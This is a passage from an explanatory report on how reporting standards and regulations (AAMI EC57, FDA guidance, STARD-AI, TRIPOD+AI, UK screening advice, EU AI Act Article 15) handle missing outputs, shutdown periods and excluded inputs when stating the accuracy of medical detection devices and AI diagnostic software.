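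A report should state both the coverage and the rule for scoring windows with no output, so that readers can calculate the device's success rate among answered windows. Here, dividing 90.0% by the 97.0% coverage gives 92.8%. If the coverage is missing, readers could think that 90.0% and 92.8% describe different devices.

### The heart-monitor standard and periods of shutdown

EC57 is unusual in requiring separate figures for shutdown, which AAMI defines as any period when the algorithm isn't detecting or classifying heartbeats, for instance because of noise or a lost signal. For each recording, the evaluator must report the total shutdown time and the share of beats the algorithm missed during it, both overall and by beat type. Moody's *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, a guide to the standard's software, says the device should mark these periods so that the software can count their missed beats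 separately.

These missed beats also count as errors in the main sensitivity figure. Suppose a recording contains 2,000 beats, of which the program detects 1,940, misses 20 while running and misses 40 during shutdown. Its sensitivity is 97.0%, and the share missed during shutdown is 2.0%. From these two figures, a reader can calculate the program's sensitivity while it was running by dividing 97.0% by 98.0%, the share of beats that occurred during that time, which gives 99.0%.

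The other required figures treat shutdown differently. The false positive rate for ventricular beats (early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) is the share of other beats that the program wrongly labels as ventricular. This calculation leaves out normal beats missed during shutdown. A program that shuts down whenever the signal is noisy will therefore lose sensitivity but may improve its false positive rate, because it avoids the stretches where false alarms are most likely. The same EC57 report can therefore include a sensitivity that counts beats missed during shutdown as errors and a false positive rate that excludes them.

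The standard also limits what an evaluator may leave out. The first five minutes of each recording are a learning period and do not count. For systems with special circuits for pacemaker signals, the evaluator omits six recordings from patients with pacemakers, because the old tapes did not preserve those signals well enough. Stretches of ventricular flutter or fibrillation, which have no clear beats to compare, are tested separately. The evaluator must keep everything else in a chosen database, including the noise already in the recordings.

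The required tests include the noise stress recordings, so an EC57 report contains a score on recordings with injected noise as well as results on ordinary recordings. But AAMI sets no pass mark and does not require a confidence interval. It states that the standard tests algorithms, not entire systems, and that the databases lack many of the artefacts typical of hospital recordings. The procedure also does not reproduce how often electrodes come loose on a ward. AAMI describes the results as uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings. These details come from the 1998 edition, which is named in US device guidance. The current edition is AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), reaffirmed in 2020.

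A low false positive rate can also hide a heavy burden on staff. Wang argues in *Proposed New Requirements for Testing and Reporting Performance Results of Arrhythmia Detection* that several AAMI measures do not reflect experience with real-time monitoring, and recommends reporting the actual number of false positives. According to Moody, a heart produces about 100,000 beats a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 beats falsely labeled ventricular per patient every day.

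### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews arrhythmia detectors before companies can sell them. In its *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* (2003), the FDA tells manufacturers to follow EC57 when they test beat detection, or to describe and justify another method. They should report sensitivity and specificity, use at least two databases, and test on data that was not used for development. The recordings should generally come from real patients. The FDA accepts simulated recordings only for arrhythmias too rare in the existing databases.

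The FDA wants manufacturers to test equipment faults separately from accuracy. Its guidance recommends exposing the device to radio interference, voltage dips and short power interruptions, and to shocks and vibration if it will travel in an ambulance. During and after electromagnetic disturbances, the device should "operate in an acceptable manner". The guidance does not call for measuring sensitivity and specificity under these conditions. It lists the loss of an alarm at the bedside or central station as a risk to health, but does not specify a frequency of lost signals at which to measure accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore pass the fault tests and report high accuracy without measuring the device's accuracy during a fault.

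### Checklists for medical studies

Medical journals use reporting checklists to make sure that readers can judge a study. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present one for AI-based diagnostic tests, which they developed with more than 240 people from the field. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* bear directly on failed inputs. Researchers must state:

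- the rules for including and excluding both patients and data, in the order in which they applied them
- how they handled indeterminate results
- how they handled missing data
- how many participants remained at each stage, in a diagram
- the precision of each accuracy estimate, for instance as a 95% interval.

The checklist separates excluding data from excluding patients, which is useful because a patient may stay in a study after the researchers have discarded a blurred image. But it does not specify which exclusion rule to use. The Simple Rules for ovarian masses were 88.5% accurate when unclassified masses were excluded and 66.7% accurate when they were counted as wrong. A study could report either figure and satisfy the checklist, as long as it stated the rule.

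For models that predict a patient's risk, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* guideline (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) requires researchers to describe how they handled missing data, give reasons for omitting any data, and report performance with confidence intervals. They should also describe how they examined any differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals.

One of its items requires researchers to describe how users should assess and handle poor or unavailable inputs when the model is in operation (in effect, the fallback), but it applies only to studies that develop a model. Someone who evaluates an existing model in a new hospital must explain how the study handled missing data, but not whether the hospital will handle it the same way. The mismatch described earlier, between multiple imputation in validation and default values in the clinic, could therefore go unreported.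 Collins and colleagues state that their guideline covers how to report research and "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model".

A body that decides on one particular use can be more specific. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the UK's National Screening Committee looks for before it recommends such software. Studies should include everyone screened in a given period, and ideally exclude only people whom the normal screening pathway excludes. This nearly requires studies to report the score under realistic failures, because a patient with a cloudy photograph remains in the pathway. The committee's experts suggest that removing poor or ungradable images may partly explain why manufacturers and independent researchers have reported different results for the same kind of software.

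Old photographs cannot reveal every operational failure, even if nobody removes the bad ones. Macdonald and colleagues therefore see a role for silent trials, in which the software processes new patients' photographs alongside the human graders but nobody acts on its output. Such a trial can show whether the software performs worse after it moves from a research server to the screening service's own systems. Independent tests can also reveal stalled processing and faulty connections. This advice applies to one screening programme, but a maker of wearable sensors could also run a silent trial if it has a separate source of ground truth.

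### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. These systems include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Under the article, backup plans are one way to achieve this.

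These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists accuracy among the affected duties. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. National Law Review explains that Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, while medical devices and machinery fall under the later date. A classifier in a medical exoskeleton would therefore probably have until August 2028, and an ordinary fitness tracker would generally not count as high-risk.

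Article 15 doesn't specify a metric or the conditions for evaluation. In the example of 10,000 cases, a provider could declare 95.0% by leaving out the cases with dropouts, or 90.5% by including them. Either figure would be an accuracy level with a stated metric. The 95.0% figure looks incomplete given the duty to be resilient, but the article doesn't require providers to measure accuracy during a fault, nor does it specify how often faults should occur in the test.

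Technical standards could settle these questions by specifying how providers can comply. The delay would give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (July 2026).
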